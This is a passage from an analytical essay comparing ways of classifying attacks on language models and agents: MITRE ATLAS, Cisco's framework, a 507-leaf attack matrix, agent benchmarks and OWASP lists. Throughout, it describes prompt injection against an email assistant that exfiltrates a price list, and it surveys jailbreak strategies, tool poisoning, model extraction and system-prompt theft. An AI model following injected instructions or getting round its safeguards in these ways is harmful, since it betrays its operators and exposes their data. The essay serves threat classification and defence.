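For the other 93 techniques, the tactic follows from the technique. An analyst who records LLM Prompt Obfuscation has also recorded Defense Evasion, whatever the attacker was trying to do. Recording both the tactic and the technique therefore adds information for only eight techniques. This is a problem because MITRE's own descriptions of the 93 often mention other goals.

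Evade AI Model shows how the pairs can work well. An attacker alters or fabricates an input so that a model misreads it. A fake face may pass a biometric check (Initial Access), altered malware may slip past an AI-based scanner (Defense Evasion), and a doctored road sign may make a car do the wrong thing (Impact). The method is the same in each case, and an analyst can record which of the three goals applied.

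All 77 sub-techniques in the July 2026 ATLAS file have the same tactics as their parents, whereas a sub-technique in ATT&CK can have fewer. For example, Embed Malware (hiding malicious code in a model file) belongs to both AI Attack Staging and Persistence because its parent, Manipulate AI Model, does.

"Achieves" is also a strong word for this relation, since a model may ignore an injected prompt. An incident record still has to note what the attacker was trying to do and whether they succeeded.

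### The email assistant in ATLAS

ATLAS describes the theft of the price list in some detail.

| Step | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker writes the instruction | LLM Prompt Crafting | Resource Development |
| The attacker hides it in white letters | LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Defense Evasion |
| The attacker emails it to the company | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Initial Access |
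| The assistant follows it | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Execution |
| The assistant finds the price list | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools | Collection |
| The assistant sends the list out | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Exfiltration |
| The company loses the tender | External Harms: Financial Harm | Impact |

The steps help a defender because each is a different chance to stop the attack. A mail filter might find the white text, a limit on file searches would protect the price list, and a rule about outside addresses would stop the last message. But counting labels would count this one email seven times.

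None of the labels explains why the attack on the assistant worked. Each technique in the file has a name, a description, dates, the kinds of system it applies to and sometimes a reference to ATT&CK, but no field for the underlying weakness.

Readers can infer some of this information by comparing the links in a fourth relation, "mitigates", which connects defences to techniques. MITRE lists segmenting an agent's components as a defence against Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, but not against LLM Prompt Injection. This is consistent with the earlier example of the Reader and Actor, where segmentation changes permissions and not the model.

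The honest supplier's email is harder to record, because MITRE defines both of these techniques as things an adversary does.

### The two tactics specific to AI

Fourteen of the 16 ATLAS tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The exceptions, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, fit MITRE's definition of a tactic less well than most of the others.

MITRE describes AI Model Access as an attempt to gain some level of access to a model. Like Initial Access, this can be a short-term goal. The problem is the four techniques listed under AI Model Access.

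| Technique | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| AI Model Inference API Access | The ability to send queries to the model through its programming interface |
| AI-Enabled Product or Service | The use of a product with the model inside |
| Physical Environment Access | Access to the place where the model's sensors collect data |
| Full AI Model Access | Complete knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters |

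These are mostly kinds of access rather than ways to get it. An attacker might get "full" access by stealing a file, bribing an engineer or downloading a model that its developer had published. NIST's diagram for predictive AI treats similar facts as capabilities, separate from objectives and methods. They are most useful as conditions of an attack, because a defender needs to record the level of access to know which attacks are possible. An attacker with full access can calculate a misleading input directly from the model's parameters, while one who can only send queries needs many more attempts and, as MITRE notes, generally gets worse results.

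AI Attack Staging is a phase in which the adversary adapts the attack, using what they already know about the target and the access they already have. MITRE's description of every other tactic begins with what the adversary is trying to do, but its description of this one begins with an activity. The techniques include training a copy of the victim's model to practise on, crafting misleading inputs and checking that they work.

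Resource Development, which ATLAS took from ATT&CK, also covers preparation, and its boundary with AI Attack Staging is unclear. ATLAS classifies preparing a misleading image for a classifier as Craft Adversarial Data, under AI Attack Staging, but preparing a malicious prompt for a language model as LLM Prompt Crafting, under Resource Development. The tactic changes with the kind of model, although in both cases the attacker's purpose is to make an input that will cause a model to misbehave.

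Generate Deepfakes and Generate Malicious Commands are also listed under AI Attack Staging, but they fit the definition even less well. MITRE defines the tactic as preparing an attack on the target AI model, and a criminal who clones a director's voice to deceive an accountant isn't attacking any model.

### Techniques that take their names from results

The word "jailbreak" describes what the attacker achieves, which is getting past a model's safeguards, and attackers can do this in very different ways. Under LLM Jailbreak, MITRE lists nine common prompting strategies, such as role play, translating the request into code or another language, and a long conversation that begins innocently. MITRE also includes retraining the model to refuse less and removing the safeguards around it.

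ATLAS covers both prompting and retraining in one entry with no sub-techniques. The differences between them would justify separate entries under the criteria that Strom and colleagues set out for ATT&CK. An attacker can prompt a model just by conversing with it, and the company that runs the model can watch for suspicious conversations. Retraining requires the model's parameters, and there may be nobody watching if the attacker does it on their own computer.

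The Defense Evasion tactic doesn't fit jailbreaks well either, because in ATLAS it means avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, while a jailbreak overcomes a refusal. A model may classify a request as dangerous and refuse it, then comply when the user presents it as fiction.

LLM Data Leakage is also named after a result. In MITRE's description, the attacker writes prompts that make a model reveal sensitive information, which may come from its training data, from a connected data source or from other users. These leaks have different failure mechanisms. A model that repeats a customer's address from its training data has memorised it. An assistant that opens a confidential file for the wrong employee has too much permission. If a chatbot shows one customer another customer's messages, the service has failed to keep their sessions apart. Retraining the model on cleaner data would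 help only with the first leak.

The LLM Data Leakage entry can also overlap with more precise ones. In EchoLeak, Copilot's software requested an image from an address that contained the stolen data. ATLAS covers this method under LLM Response Rendering, but the incident also fits LLM Data Leakage. Both are techniques under Exfiltration, although LLM Data Leakage describes what happened to the data rather than how it left.

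External Harms, a technique under the Impact tactic, is the furthest from describing an attack method. Its sub-techniques are Financial Harm, Reputational Harm, Societal Harm, User Harm and AI Intellectual Property Theft. MITRE defines Financial Harm as the loss of money, property or other assets through theft, fraud or pressure to pay. This definition describes an effect, which nobody can look for in a computer's logs as they would a technique. The categories also overlap, since User Harm includes financial and reputational harm to individuals.

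Some names of this kind follow MITRE's rules. Strom and colleagues let a technique describe what the attacker gains, mainly under the Discovery tactic, so Discover AI Model Family is acceptable even though the attacker might identify the family from a manual or by questioning the model. External Harms is harder to justify, because it describes neither an action nor anything the attacker learns.

### Goals in the description but not in the links

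MITRE places LLM Prompt Injection under the Execution tactic alone, but its description of the technique also covers effects that correspond to four other tactics. According to the description, an injection can be an initial access vector (Initial Access), bypass defences (Defense Evasion), allow the attacker to issue privileged commands (Privilege Escalation) and have effects that last for a whole session (Persistence).

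The single link to Execution is easier to defend than the description. ATLAS has other techniques for disguising an injected prompt and for delivering it, such as planting it on a web page that an agent will read. That leaves the moment when the model follows the instruction, which fits reasonably under Execution. The match isn't exact, because MITRE defines Execution as running malicious code and an injected prompt may be an ordinary English sentence. An analyst who relies on the description could reasonably choose Initial Access for an attack that a colleague has filed under Execution.

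The same argument doesn't justify the links for LLM Jailbreak. MITRE writes in one sentence that attackers may jailbreak a model for Privilege Escalation, to use its tools, or to turn an agent into a channel for Command and Control. But it links the technique to Privilege Escalation and not to Command and Control. MITRE could explain the missing link by saying that controlling an agent remotely already has its own entry, AI Agent. However, using an agent's tools also has its own entry, and LLM Jailbreak is still linked to Privilege Escalation. To be consistent, MITRE would have to add the link to Command and Control or remove the one to Privilege Escalation.

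ATLAS lists Training Data Poisoning under only one tactic, Persistence, which means keeping a foothold. That suits an attacker who plants a backdoor in a model to use later, but not the spammer described by Barreno and colleagues, who poisons a filter so that it blocks legitimate mail. This spammer wants to disrupt the victim's work and may never come back. MITRE's description of the technique includes degrading a model's performance, but to record disruption as the goal, an analyst would have to use a different technique listed under Impact, such as Erode AI Model Integrity.

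### One method under several names

ATLAS can record several goals for one method by linking the technique to several tactics, but it often creates a separate entry for each goal instead. The clearest example is model extraction, in which an attacker sends many queries to a private model and trains a copy on the answers. ATLAS lists this as Train Proxy via Replication, under AI Attack Staging, if the attacker wants the copy for practising other attacks, and as Extract AI Model, under Exfiltration, if the aim is to take the model. MITRE describes the procedure in almost the same words in both entries. The queries may look identical to the victim, who then has to guess the attacker's purpose before choosing a label.

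ATLAS also has two entries, with different names, for stealing a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. The theft counts as Discovery if the attacker wants to learn how to get round the system, and as Exfiltration if the instructions themselves are worth stealing. ATT&CK's two entries for deleting files work the same way.

Misuse of an agent's tools is spread more widely. A tool here is a function that lets an agent act, for instance by sending mail or searching files.

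| Entry | Tactics |
|---|---|
| AI Agent Tool Invocation | Execution, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement |
| AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | Credential Access |
| Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools | Collection |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Exfiltration |
| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Impact |

Together these five entries cover seven tactics. The separate names have some practical value, because a company would protect stored passwords differently from customer records. But anyone who wants to know how often attackers misuse agents' tools has to find all five entries and add up their counts. A single technique linked to all seven tactics would give the same information about goals, and the 2026 format allows it.

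The first entry in that table was called LLM Plugin Compromise until September 2025, when MITRE gave it a name that describes an action instead of a result. The change brought the entry closer to the definition of a technique.

MITRE made a more substantial improvement in July 2026, when it divided AI Agent Tool Poisoning into three sub-techniques. In Definition and Instructions, the attacker hides orders in the text that explains the tool to the model. In Implementation, the attacker changes the tool's code, for example so that an email tool secretly copies every message to a stranger. In Runtime Response, the tool returns an answer that contains instructions for the model. MITRE points out that the changed code works even if the model never follows a malicious instruction, whereas the poisoned description and the poisoned answer work only if the model reads them as orders or trustworthy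 facts. The sub-techniques therefore come close to separating failure mechanisms, and a defender can use them to decide whether to inspect the code or the text.

MITRE also gives rules for telling these cases from similar ones. If a legitimate tool fetches a poisoned document, the case counts as AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning. If an agent reads malicious text on the attacker's own website, the case may count as Drive-by Compromise. Analysts can still disagree about the facts of an incident, but rules like these make them more likely to choose the same entry once the facts are clear.

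### What the maturity labels measure

An entry in ATT&CK doesn't prove that any attacker has used the technique. In September 2025 MITRE added a separate field to ATLAS, called technique maturity, for evidence of such use.

| Label | Evidence required | Techniques in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique worked in research | 5 |
| Demonstrated | It worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic AI system | 51 |
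| Realized | A real attacker used it in an incident | 45 |

Maturity is an additional axis because it can vary independently of goal and method. It measures the quality of the evidence for an attack, not how frequent or harmful the attack is. One documented incident is enough for "realized", and a common attack that nobody has reported could stay at "demonstrated".

A technique and its sub-techniques can also have different labels. LLM Prompt Injection and its direct form are labelled "realized", but the indirect form is only "demonstrated". A company that filtered the catalogue for realized sub-techniques would exclude the one that describes the attack on its email assistant. Barracuda's samples of phishing emails with hidden instructions suggest that the "demonstrated" label is too cautious or out of date.

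Deepfake-Assisted Phishing is a more obvious anomaly. MITRE labels it "feasible", the lowest of the three labels, yet the same entry describes extensive criminal campaigns and cites a case in which the engineering firm Arup reportedly lost $25 million. The label might not be higher because "realized" requires an incident that targets an AI system, and these criminals deceived people. But MITRE labels the parent technique, Phishing, "realized", so it doesn't seem to apply that condition consistently.

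### When mixed levels are acceptable

Defenders could reply that none of this matters much, because they use ATLAS to look up attacks and find defences. For that purpose, entries need to be easy to find and keep the same meaning over time. Someone worried about jailbreaks will search for "jailbreak", and a stricter catalogue that split the subject across a dozen methods might be less useful to them. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) recommends that software teams assess the catalogue for a similar reason. In the firm's experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a formality.

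The reply holds when people use the entries one at a time. A team modelling threats to a new chatbot can go through the list and ask whether each item could happen, and it makes little difference whether an item is a method or a result. The category matters little in testing too. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts for imitating prompt injection against a company's chatbot, and the tester can find exactly what to send in the script, whatever the category.

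That reply fails when people count or compare entries. If a company sorts a year of incidents by ATLAS tactic, every prompt injection will appear under Execution. Unless the analysts also recorded the later steps, the company can't tell from the table how many of the attackers were after data. A claim to cover 90 of the 101 techniques would be no more meaningful, because one technique includes every form of jailbreak and another is harm to the outside world. The reply also fails when an entry covers several failure mechanisms, as LLM Data Leakage does, because someone who finds the entry still doesn't know which repair is needed.

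The reply depends on entries being findable and stable, and ATLAS only partly meets those conditions. MITRE has worked to make entries findable, with a searchable graph of the catalogue and an agent that answers questions about it, but some cross-references are wrong. In the July 2026 file, the entry on using stolen browser cookies refers readers to technique 0103 for the theft, but 0103 is Deploy AI Agent and the theft is 0113. Exploitation for Credential Access and Exploitation for Defense Evasion point to the same ATT&CK technique, although ATT&CK has a separate technique for each.

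Analysts must now also choose between ATLAS and ATT&CK. In October 2026 MITRE added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK's main matrix, so some attacks may have an entry in both. The two lists of tactics have also diverged. MITRE replaced Defense Evasion in ATT&CK in April 2026, but ATLAS still had it in July, when it contained more techniques than any other ATLAS tactic.

ATLAS entries kept their numbers when MITRE changed "ML" to "AI" throughout the catalogue and when it renamed LLM Plugin Compromise, so old records still lead to the right place. Reorganising the catalogue can break that link. A third-party guide, also called *MITRE ATLAS*, lists Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool as a new technique in February 2026. The guide took its version details from a security vendor, but the numbering in the July file supports it, because 0104 is missing between two techniques from late January. The method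 is now a sub-technique of Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, numbered 0115.002, with a creation date of 31 July 2026. An incident report that cited the February entry would have been out of date within six months. With monthly releases, a technique number is reliable only alongside the version it came from.

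## Goal and method as separate axes for attacks on language models, 2023 to 2026

ATLAS has two entries for copying a model through its answers, because an attacker may want the copy either for practice or to keep. Such duplication is typical of a hierarchy, in which an analyst chooses a goal and then picks from the methods listed under it. In a matrix, the goals are rows and the methods are columns, and the analyst chooses one of each independently. MITRE calls its charts matrices, but they list techniques under tactics and so are closer to hierarchies.

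### Thirteen labels or forty entries

Suppose a company classifies attacks on its chatbot by five goals, such as stealing data or running up the company's computing bill, and eight methods, such as role play, encoded text or instructions hidden in documents. If goals and methods are separate axes, the company needs 5 + 8 = 13 labels. In a hierarchy that lists methods under goals, each method needs a separate entry under every goal it can serve. If all eight methods can serve all five goals, the hierarchy has 5 × 8 = 40 entries.

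A real catalogue would have fewer entries, because some combinations make no sense. But the difference grows with the catalogue. A ninth method adds one label to the axes but up to five entries to the hierarchy, whose descriptions the editors then have to keep consistent.

With separate axes for goal and method, the company can also count every use of encoded text by adding up one column. An analyst who doesn't know what an attacker wanted can record the method and leave the goal blank.

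One practical advantage of a hierarchy is that each entry can give advice for a particular combination of goal and method. For example, the entry for hidden instructions that run up costs can recommend a spending limit, and the entry for those that steal data can recommend limits on outgoing messages. A matrix needs 40 cells to hold the same advice, plus a rule for attacks that use two methods at once. The 2026 format of ATLAS is a compromise, since it can link one technique to several tactics without implying that every pair is possible.

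### The reversed "tactic"

Jailbreak researchers separated goal from method early. In *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023), Abhinav Rao and colleagues classified jailbreaks separately by intent and by type. The intent is what the attacker wants, such as leaked information or a model that performs badly. The type is how the attacker words the prompt, for instance by repeating an instruction or setting up a role play. The same role play can serve either intent, so an analyst can't infer the intent from the type alone.

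A year later, Liwei Jiang and colleagues used the word "tactic" for the method. Their WildTeaming project (2024) searched real conversations between users and chatbots and found about 5,700 clusters of "jailbreak tactics". The harmful request is the goal, and a tactic in this sense is a way of disguising it, such as placing it in a fictional scene. One prompt can combine several tactics.

This reverses ATT&CK's usage, in which the tactic is the goal and the fictional scene would be a technique or sub-technique. WildTeaming's usage is closer to the ordinary meaning that Bejtlich defended, so neither usage is a mistake. But a company that merged WildTeaming's examples with an incident log based on ATLAS would find "fictional scene" and "Exfiltration" in the same list of tactics.

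### Cisco's nineteen objectives

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, December 2025) calls an attacker's goals "objectives" instead of "tactics". It divides threats into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Procedures are a fourth level, but the report doesn't list them because there are too many and they change too fast. Objectives are the "why" of an attack, like tactics in ATT&CK, and techniques are the "how". However, the report also contrasts an attacker's strategic intent with "tactical methods", which uses "tactical" to describe the method instead of the goal.

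Chang and colleagues define objectives as "the ultimate goals or motives" behind an attack. This definition combines motives with goals, and three of the objectives show a wider mixture.

| Objective | Techniques under it | What the objective describes |
|---|---|---|
| Model Theft / Extraction | Model Extraction, Model Inversion | Mainly a goal |
| Masquerading / Obfuscation / Impersonation | One, with the same name | A method |
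| Jailbreak | One, with the same name | A result that serves some further goal |

Model theft is a plausible goal, since an attacker may want the model for its own sake. But model inversion, one of the two techniques listed under it, fits poorly because it reconstructs information about the training data, and an attacker who uses it may not want the model itself. Model inversion would fit better under Data Privacy Violations, another of the 19 objectives.

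Masquerading is a method. In Cisco's own example, an attacker registers a malicious tool under the same name as a company's database tool, and the company's agents send their queries to the attacker. The attacker wants the data, and the false name is a way to get it. For this reason, ATT&CK lists Masquerading as a technique under the goal of avoiding detection.

Jailbreak is less clear-cut, as it was in ATLAS. Some people jailbreak models just to show that they can, but Chang and colleagues also describe attackers who do it to get hate speech, malicious code or disinformation. For these attackers the jailbreak is a means, and the content they want falls under a separate objective, Harmful / Misleading / Inaccurate Content. An analyst who has to choose one objective for such an attack could reasonably pick either.

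The framework is a strict hierarchy that places each technique under a single objective, although Chang and colleagues acknowledge that techniques often support several. For example, they place Detection Evasion under Supply Chain Compromise but write that it helps with nearly all the other objectives. A company that tests its defences one objective at a time could miss the use of Detection Evasion in attacks with those other objectives.

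Some methods are listed more than once. Obfuscation, meaning disguised wording, is a subtechnique of direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking. Attacks that work through several agents also appear under all three. If goal and method were separate axes, each of these methods would need only one label.

The largest group of subtechniques, Harmful Content, has a different problem. Its 25 entries, more than a fifth of the total, include profanity, animal abuse and unauthorised medical advice. These are kinds of output, and a defender cannot tell from them how an attacker obtained it. Hallucination is also on the list, although a model can invent facts without any attacker. The list is useful for deciding what a filter should block, but it inflates the framework's count of attack methods.

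The framework's numbering differs between its main text and its full list, so anyone citing it should give names as well as numbers. Number 1.3 is Multi-Agent Prompt Injection in the main text but Goal Manipulation in the full list. The second objective is data theft in the main text but Jailbreak in the full list.

### A matrix of 507 entries

The security company Palo Alto Networks has built a much larger scheme with two axes. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether public benchmarks, the standard tests for models, cover the attacks in the research literature, so they needed a list of attacks that didn't come from the benchmarks.

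Iyer and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract every named attack from 932 papers published between 2023 and the first half of 2026. The search covered only attacks on a model in use, so it left out data poisoning. It found 6,366 mentions, which they reduced to 2,521 distinct attacks by merging duplicates and alternative names. One method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), had 29 names across 376 papers. GCG uses a model's internal calculations to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply with a request.

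Iyer and colleagues then arranged the attacks in a tree with 507 leaves, the entries with nothing beneath them. Jailbreaking is the largest branch, with 316 leaves, followed by methods of generating attacks, such as GCG, with 77. Prompt injection has 47, information disclosure 35, service disruption 26 and manipulation of how a model generates text 6. The papers supplied examples for only 401 of the leaves. The team added the other 106, such as an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation, from the wider security literature or by reasoning about possible threats, so the number of leaves depends partly on the team's choices.

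The tree groups attacks by how researchers write about them. To compare benchmarks, Iyer and colleagues placed the same leaves in a separate matrix of four targets and six techniques.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment bypass | 78 | 108 | 125 | 53 | 0 | 13 | 377 |
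| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 | 0 | 68 |
| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 35 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 27 |
| Total | 110 | 122 | 132 | 61 | 49 | 33 | 507 |

The four targets come from STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of threats. Bypassing a model's safety training corresponds to tampering, hijacking to elevation of privilege, and the other two to information disclosure and denial of service. Iyer and colleagues left out spoofing and repudiation, which they consider inapplicable to attacks on a model in use.

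A tree and a matrix can both be useful for classifying an attack method such as GCG. GCG belongs with the methods of generating attacks in the tree, because researchers study it as a search procedure, and this classification can help someone looking for papers. In the matrix it belongs under safety bypass and obfuscation because of what its output does to a model, which is more useful to someone planning a test.

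The two schemes are less independent than the paper suggests, though. For 333 leaves, about two-thirds of the total, the technique column follows from the leaf's place in the tree. The team assigned the other 174 by hand, according to which defence each attack gets past. The paper lists six groups of hand-assigned leaves, including all 77 methods of generating attacks and all 35 kinds of information disclosure, but these add up to 218 rather than 174. Either some of these leaves are also among the 333 or one of the numbers is wrong.

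The matrix shows that the leaves are unevenly distributed. Three-quarters of them concern safety bypass, and 45 of the 49 leaves for indirect injection concern hijacking. Five combinations have no leaves. A tree would not show these gaps, because it contains only the entries somebody decided to include.

### Do the columns describe methods?

The column names sound like methods, but Iyer and colleagues define each one by the defence that would stop the attack.

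| Column | What would stop the attack |
|---|---|
| Instructional | A model that always follows the right instructions when several conflict |
| Persuasion | Safety training that withstands social manipulation |
| Obfuscation | A model that can decode any form of text |
| Cross-modal | Safety measures that work as well for images and sound as for text |
| Indirect injection | A model that always tells system, user and outside data apart |
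| Model internals | Defences built into the model's architecture |

A missing defence is a fact about the system, so these definitions describe failure mechanisms, or at least the safeguards whose failure lets an attack through. Translating a request into a rare language and writing it in a computer code are different attacker actions, but they share the obfuscation column because a model that could interpret both would block both. This grouping is more useful for planning repairs than a plain list of methods.

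However, the definitions don't always determine which column an attack belongs in. GCG adds its string of characters to a harmful request but leaves the request in plain words. There is no hidden message to decode, so by that definition GCG doesn't belong under obfuscation. Iyer and colleagues also associate the obfuscation column with getting past input filters, and a filter that rejects gibberish might well stop GCG. But filtering and decoding are different defences, and improving one would not improve the other.

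Attacks that defeat two defences are harder to classify. Suppose a story hidden in a web page persuades a chatbot to give its user instructions for making a weapon. The chatbot has treated outside text as authoritative, and its safety training has also failed. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge such attacks but call them compound, and the cell for safety bypass by indirect injection has no leaves. The attack would fit that cell easily if the columns recorded only how the text reached the model.

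The rows have a similar difficulty, because the rule that separates safety bypass from hijacking depends on how the system fails and not on what the attacker wants. Iyer and colleagues ask whether the attack succeeds through what the model writes or through what it does. This rule is clear, and the two outcomes need different defences, since a content filter can catch harmful text while access controls limit harmful actions.

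For example, the thief of the price list wants information, but the theft counts as hijacking under the rule because the email assistant has to use its mail tool. That may be why the cell for exfiltration by indirect injection has no leaves, although EchoLeak was a well-known attack of this kind. Iyer and colleagues attribute the empty cell to limits in their collection of papers.

### What the benchmarks leave out

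Iyer and colleagues first compared the matrix with three large benchmarks, reading the documentation of each and matching its attacks to cells by hand.

| Benchmark | Size | Targets | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18 attack methods, 510 harmful behaviours | Safety bypass | Persuasion and obfuscation; partly instructional and cross-modal |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 cases | Hijacking, exfiltration | Indirect injection |
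| AgentDojo | 629 cases | Hijacking, exfiltration | Indirect injection |

Together they cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 4 without the two that HarmBench covers only partly. Three more benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, add no cells because the jailbreaks they test fall within HarmBench's cells. None of the six benchmarks tests any attack in the service disruption row or the model internals column.

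The gap in service disruption exists because the benchmarks check what a model writes, and an attack on availability can leave the answer intact. The OverThink attack made the model use up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens, yet the model still answered correctly. A test that looked only at the answer would count this as a successful defence, even though the company running the model paid for the extra tokens. Iyer and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring cost, delay and the number of tokens.

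Attacks on model internals need a different kind of test because many of them require access to the model's parameters. One such attack, which suppresses the words a model uses to refuse, succeeded 96 per cent of the time on the harmful requests in AdvBench, compared with 69 per cent for GCG. The benchmarks test GCG but not the suppression attack.

The 25 per cent figure still needs care because it treats every cell as equally important. The six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 leaves, about 80 per cent. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure because the number of leaves mainly reflects what researchers have chosen to study. Their objection to the higher figure is fair, but the lower one depends on where they drew the rows and columns, and it includes five cells with no leaves. Neither percentage measures how much of the real danger the benchmarks cover. The finding that a whole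 row and a whole column have no tests is more secure, because it would remain true if somebody merged or split the other rows or columns.

The paper also says that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common. HarmBench shares none with the other two, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells. One of these is exfiltration by indirect injection, the cell without leaves. InjecAgent alone has 544 test cases of data theft for it, so the attack was already familiar in 2024. The cell is empty more because of how the team sorted its leaves than because of a lack of research.

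### Vector and objective

A smaller scheme separates goal from method more clearly. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) compares the security of language models that companies use to run agents. It classifies each attack by its objective and by its vector, meaning how the attack reaches the model.

The two vectors are direct and indirect, the same division as for prompt injection. The six objectives are data exfiltration, content injection, manipulation of decisions and behaviour, denial of service, compromise of systems and tools, and bypassing content policy. These eight labels give twelve combinations. The web page with the hidden story, which was a problem in the larger matrix, is an indirect attack to bypass content policy.

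However, the vector gives little information about technique. It does not distinguish a role play from a request in code, because both are direct attacks. The scheme also has no axis for failure mechanisms, because it covers only one broad kind. Bazinska and colleagues study cases in which text partly controlled by an attacker changes what the model does, and they leave out ordinary software faults such as badly set permissions. For the email assistant, the scheme would cover the model's confusion but not the excessive power of its mail tool.

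They do record the visible failure, in a second classification by "task type". It combines the vector with the part of the model's output that the attack affects (its message, its use of tools or both). This separates the theft of the price list, which makes the assistant use a tool, from the false invoice, which changes only its summary. Both are indirect attacks, but they need different repairs, and the task type helps to identify which repair each one needs.

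To test models, Bazinska and colleagues describe each threat as a "snapshot" of an agent at one moment. The snapshot contains everything the model would read, the place where the attacker's text goes in, and a way to score the result from 0 to 1. Someone modelling threats to a particular agent can list the attack vectors and the attacker's objectives, then write a snapshot for every pair that makes sense.

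The team wrote ten snapshots, each with three levels of defence, and turned them into a game. Players submitted 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The team chose the 210 strongest and ran them against 34 models. A model's vulnerability score is an average:

*V*(*m*, *T*) = (1/|*T*|) Σ *s*(*m*, *t*), summed over every snapshot *t* in *T*

Here *m* is the model, *T* is any set of snapshots and *s*(*m*, *t*) is the average score of the attacks on snapshot *t*. A higher score means a more vulnerable model. Because every snapshot has several independent labels, *T* can contain all the snapshots, only those for indirect attacks, or only those for attacks aimed at stealing data.

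The choice of *T* affected the results. The best and worst models stayed much the same whichever defence the team used, but the ranking changed considerably between task types. A company building an agent that reads strangers' mail should therefore look at the scores for indirect attacks before the overall ranking. With only ten snapshots, some of these narrower scores are based on very few situations.

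### OWASP's ranked risks

The lists developers are most likely to encounter don't use axes. They come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its "top ten" lists of security risks. OWASP published its current list for language model applications in August 2026 and a separate list for agents in December 2025. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the applications list covers models used as a component of an application, and the agents list covers models that act and have their own tools and memory.

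Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) defines several entries on the first list. Sotiropoulos (2026) defines all ten entries on the second in *Agentic Security*. Both lists are sorted below by what each entry mainly describes, with its original position in brackets.

| Kind of fact | Language model applications | Agents |
|---|---|---|
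| Attacker's short-term goal | None | Agent Goal Hijack (1) |
| Method | Prompt Injection (1), Data and Model Poisoning (5) | Tool Misuse and Exploitation (2), Memory and Context Poisoning (6), Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (9) |
| Weakness | Excessive Agency (3), Supply Chain (4), Unbounded Consumption (6), Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (9), Improper Output Handling (10) | Identity and Privilege Abuse (3), Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (4), Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (7) |
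| Failure mode or effect | Sensitive Information Disclosure (2), Misinformation (7), Hidden Context Exposure (8) | Unexpected Code Execution (5), Cascading Failures (8), Rogue Agents (10) |

Several entries could go in another row. Identity and Privilege Abuse is named for a method, but Sotiropoulos defines it by the weak limits on what agents can inherit from one another. The "goal" in Agent Goal Hijack is the agent's, and the attacker's goal is to take control of it. Sensitive Information Disclosure may be an attacker's goal or an accident. OWASP's Prompt Injection entry is broader than ATLAS's. It doesn't require an attacker because, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, it includes input from a legitimate user that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend.

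One incident can fit several entries. The theft of the price list is a prompt injection, made possible by excessive agency, that ends in the disclosure of sensitive information. On the agents' list, it is both a goal hijack and a misuse of tools. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives EchoLeak as its example of a goal hijack, but its definition of tool misuse also covers agents that leak data through legitimate tools.

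This overlap matters more now that OWASP uses incidents to help rank its list. According to Invicti, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases for the 2026 list, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. A vote among practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record.

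OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to companies' efforts to stop it, which leave fewer successful attacks to report. That may be right, but the count would also be low if victims didn't notice attacks or didn't report them. The mixed levels may also lower the count. Someone who gives the theft of the price list a single label can choose the method, the weakness or the effect, and choosing "disclosure" would lower the count for prompt injection without any change in what attackers do. Vulnerability databases may encourage such choices because they exist to record flaws in products.

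The mixture can also mislead developers who treat the ranking as an order of work. OWASP's own advice, which Invicti quotes, is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to limit the damage when somebody does fool it. For the email assistant, this means reducing the power of the mail tool, which comes under excessive agency, the third entry. A developer who follows the ranking might work on prompt injection first because it is the top entry.

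OWASP says on its website that the project's purpose is to raise awareness of the most critical risks, and it doesn't present the lists as classifications. Sotiropoulos calls the list for agents a "Compass for the Top Risks", meant to focus attention and offer practical remedies. Steve Wilson, who founded the list for language models, says in the announcement by OWASP (2026) that the incident data helped to "sharpen how we prioritize risk". Mixing levels is reasonable for this purpose, because a developer with only an hour should hear about a common attack, a dangerous permission and a damaging kind of leak. Separating them by level would make a longer document that fewer people read.

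The 2026 OWASP list has an appendix that links its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS for attacks and CWE for weaknesses. For agents, OWASP (2025) publishes a separate reference based on threat models, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*. A team can use the ranked lists to check for well-known risks it has missed, then record the goal, method and weakness separately for each risk that applies to its system.

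## Whether labellers agree, and the splitting of Defense Evasion, 2024 to 2026

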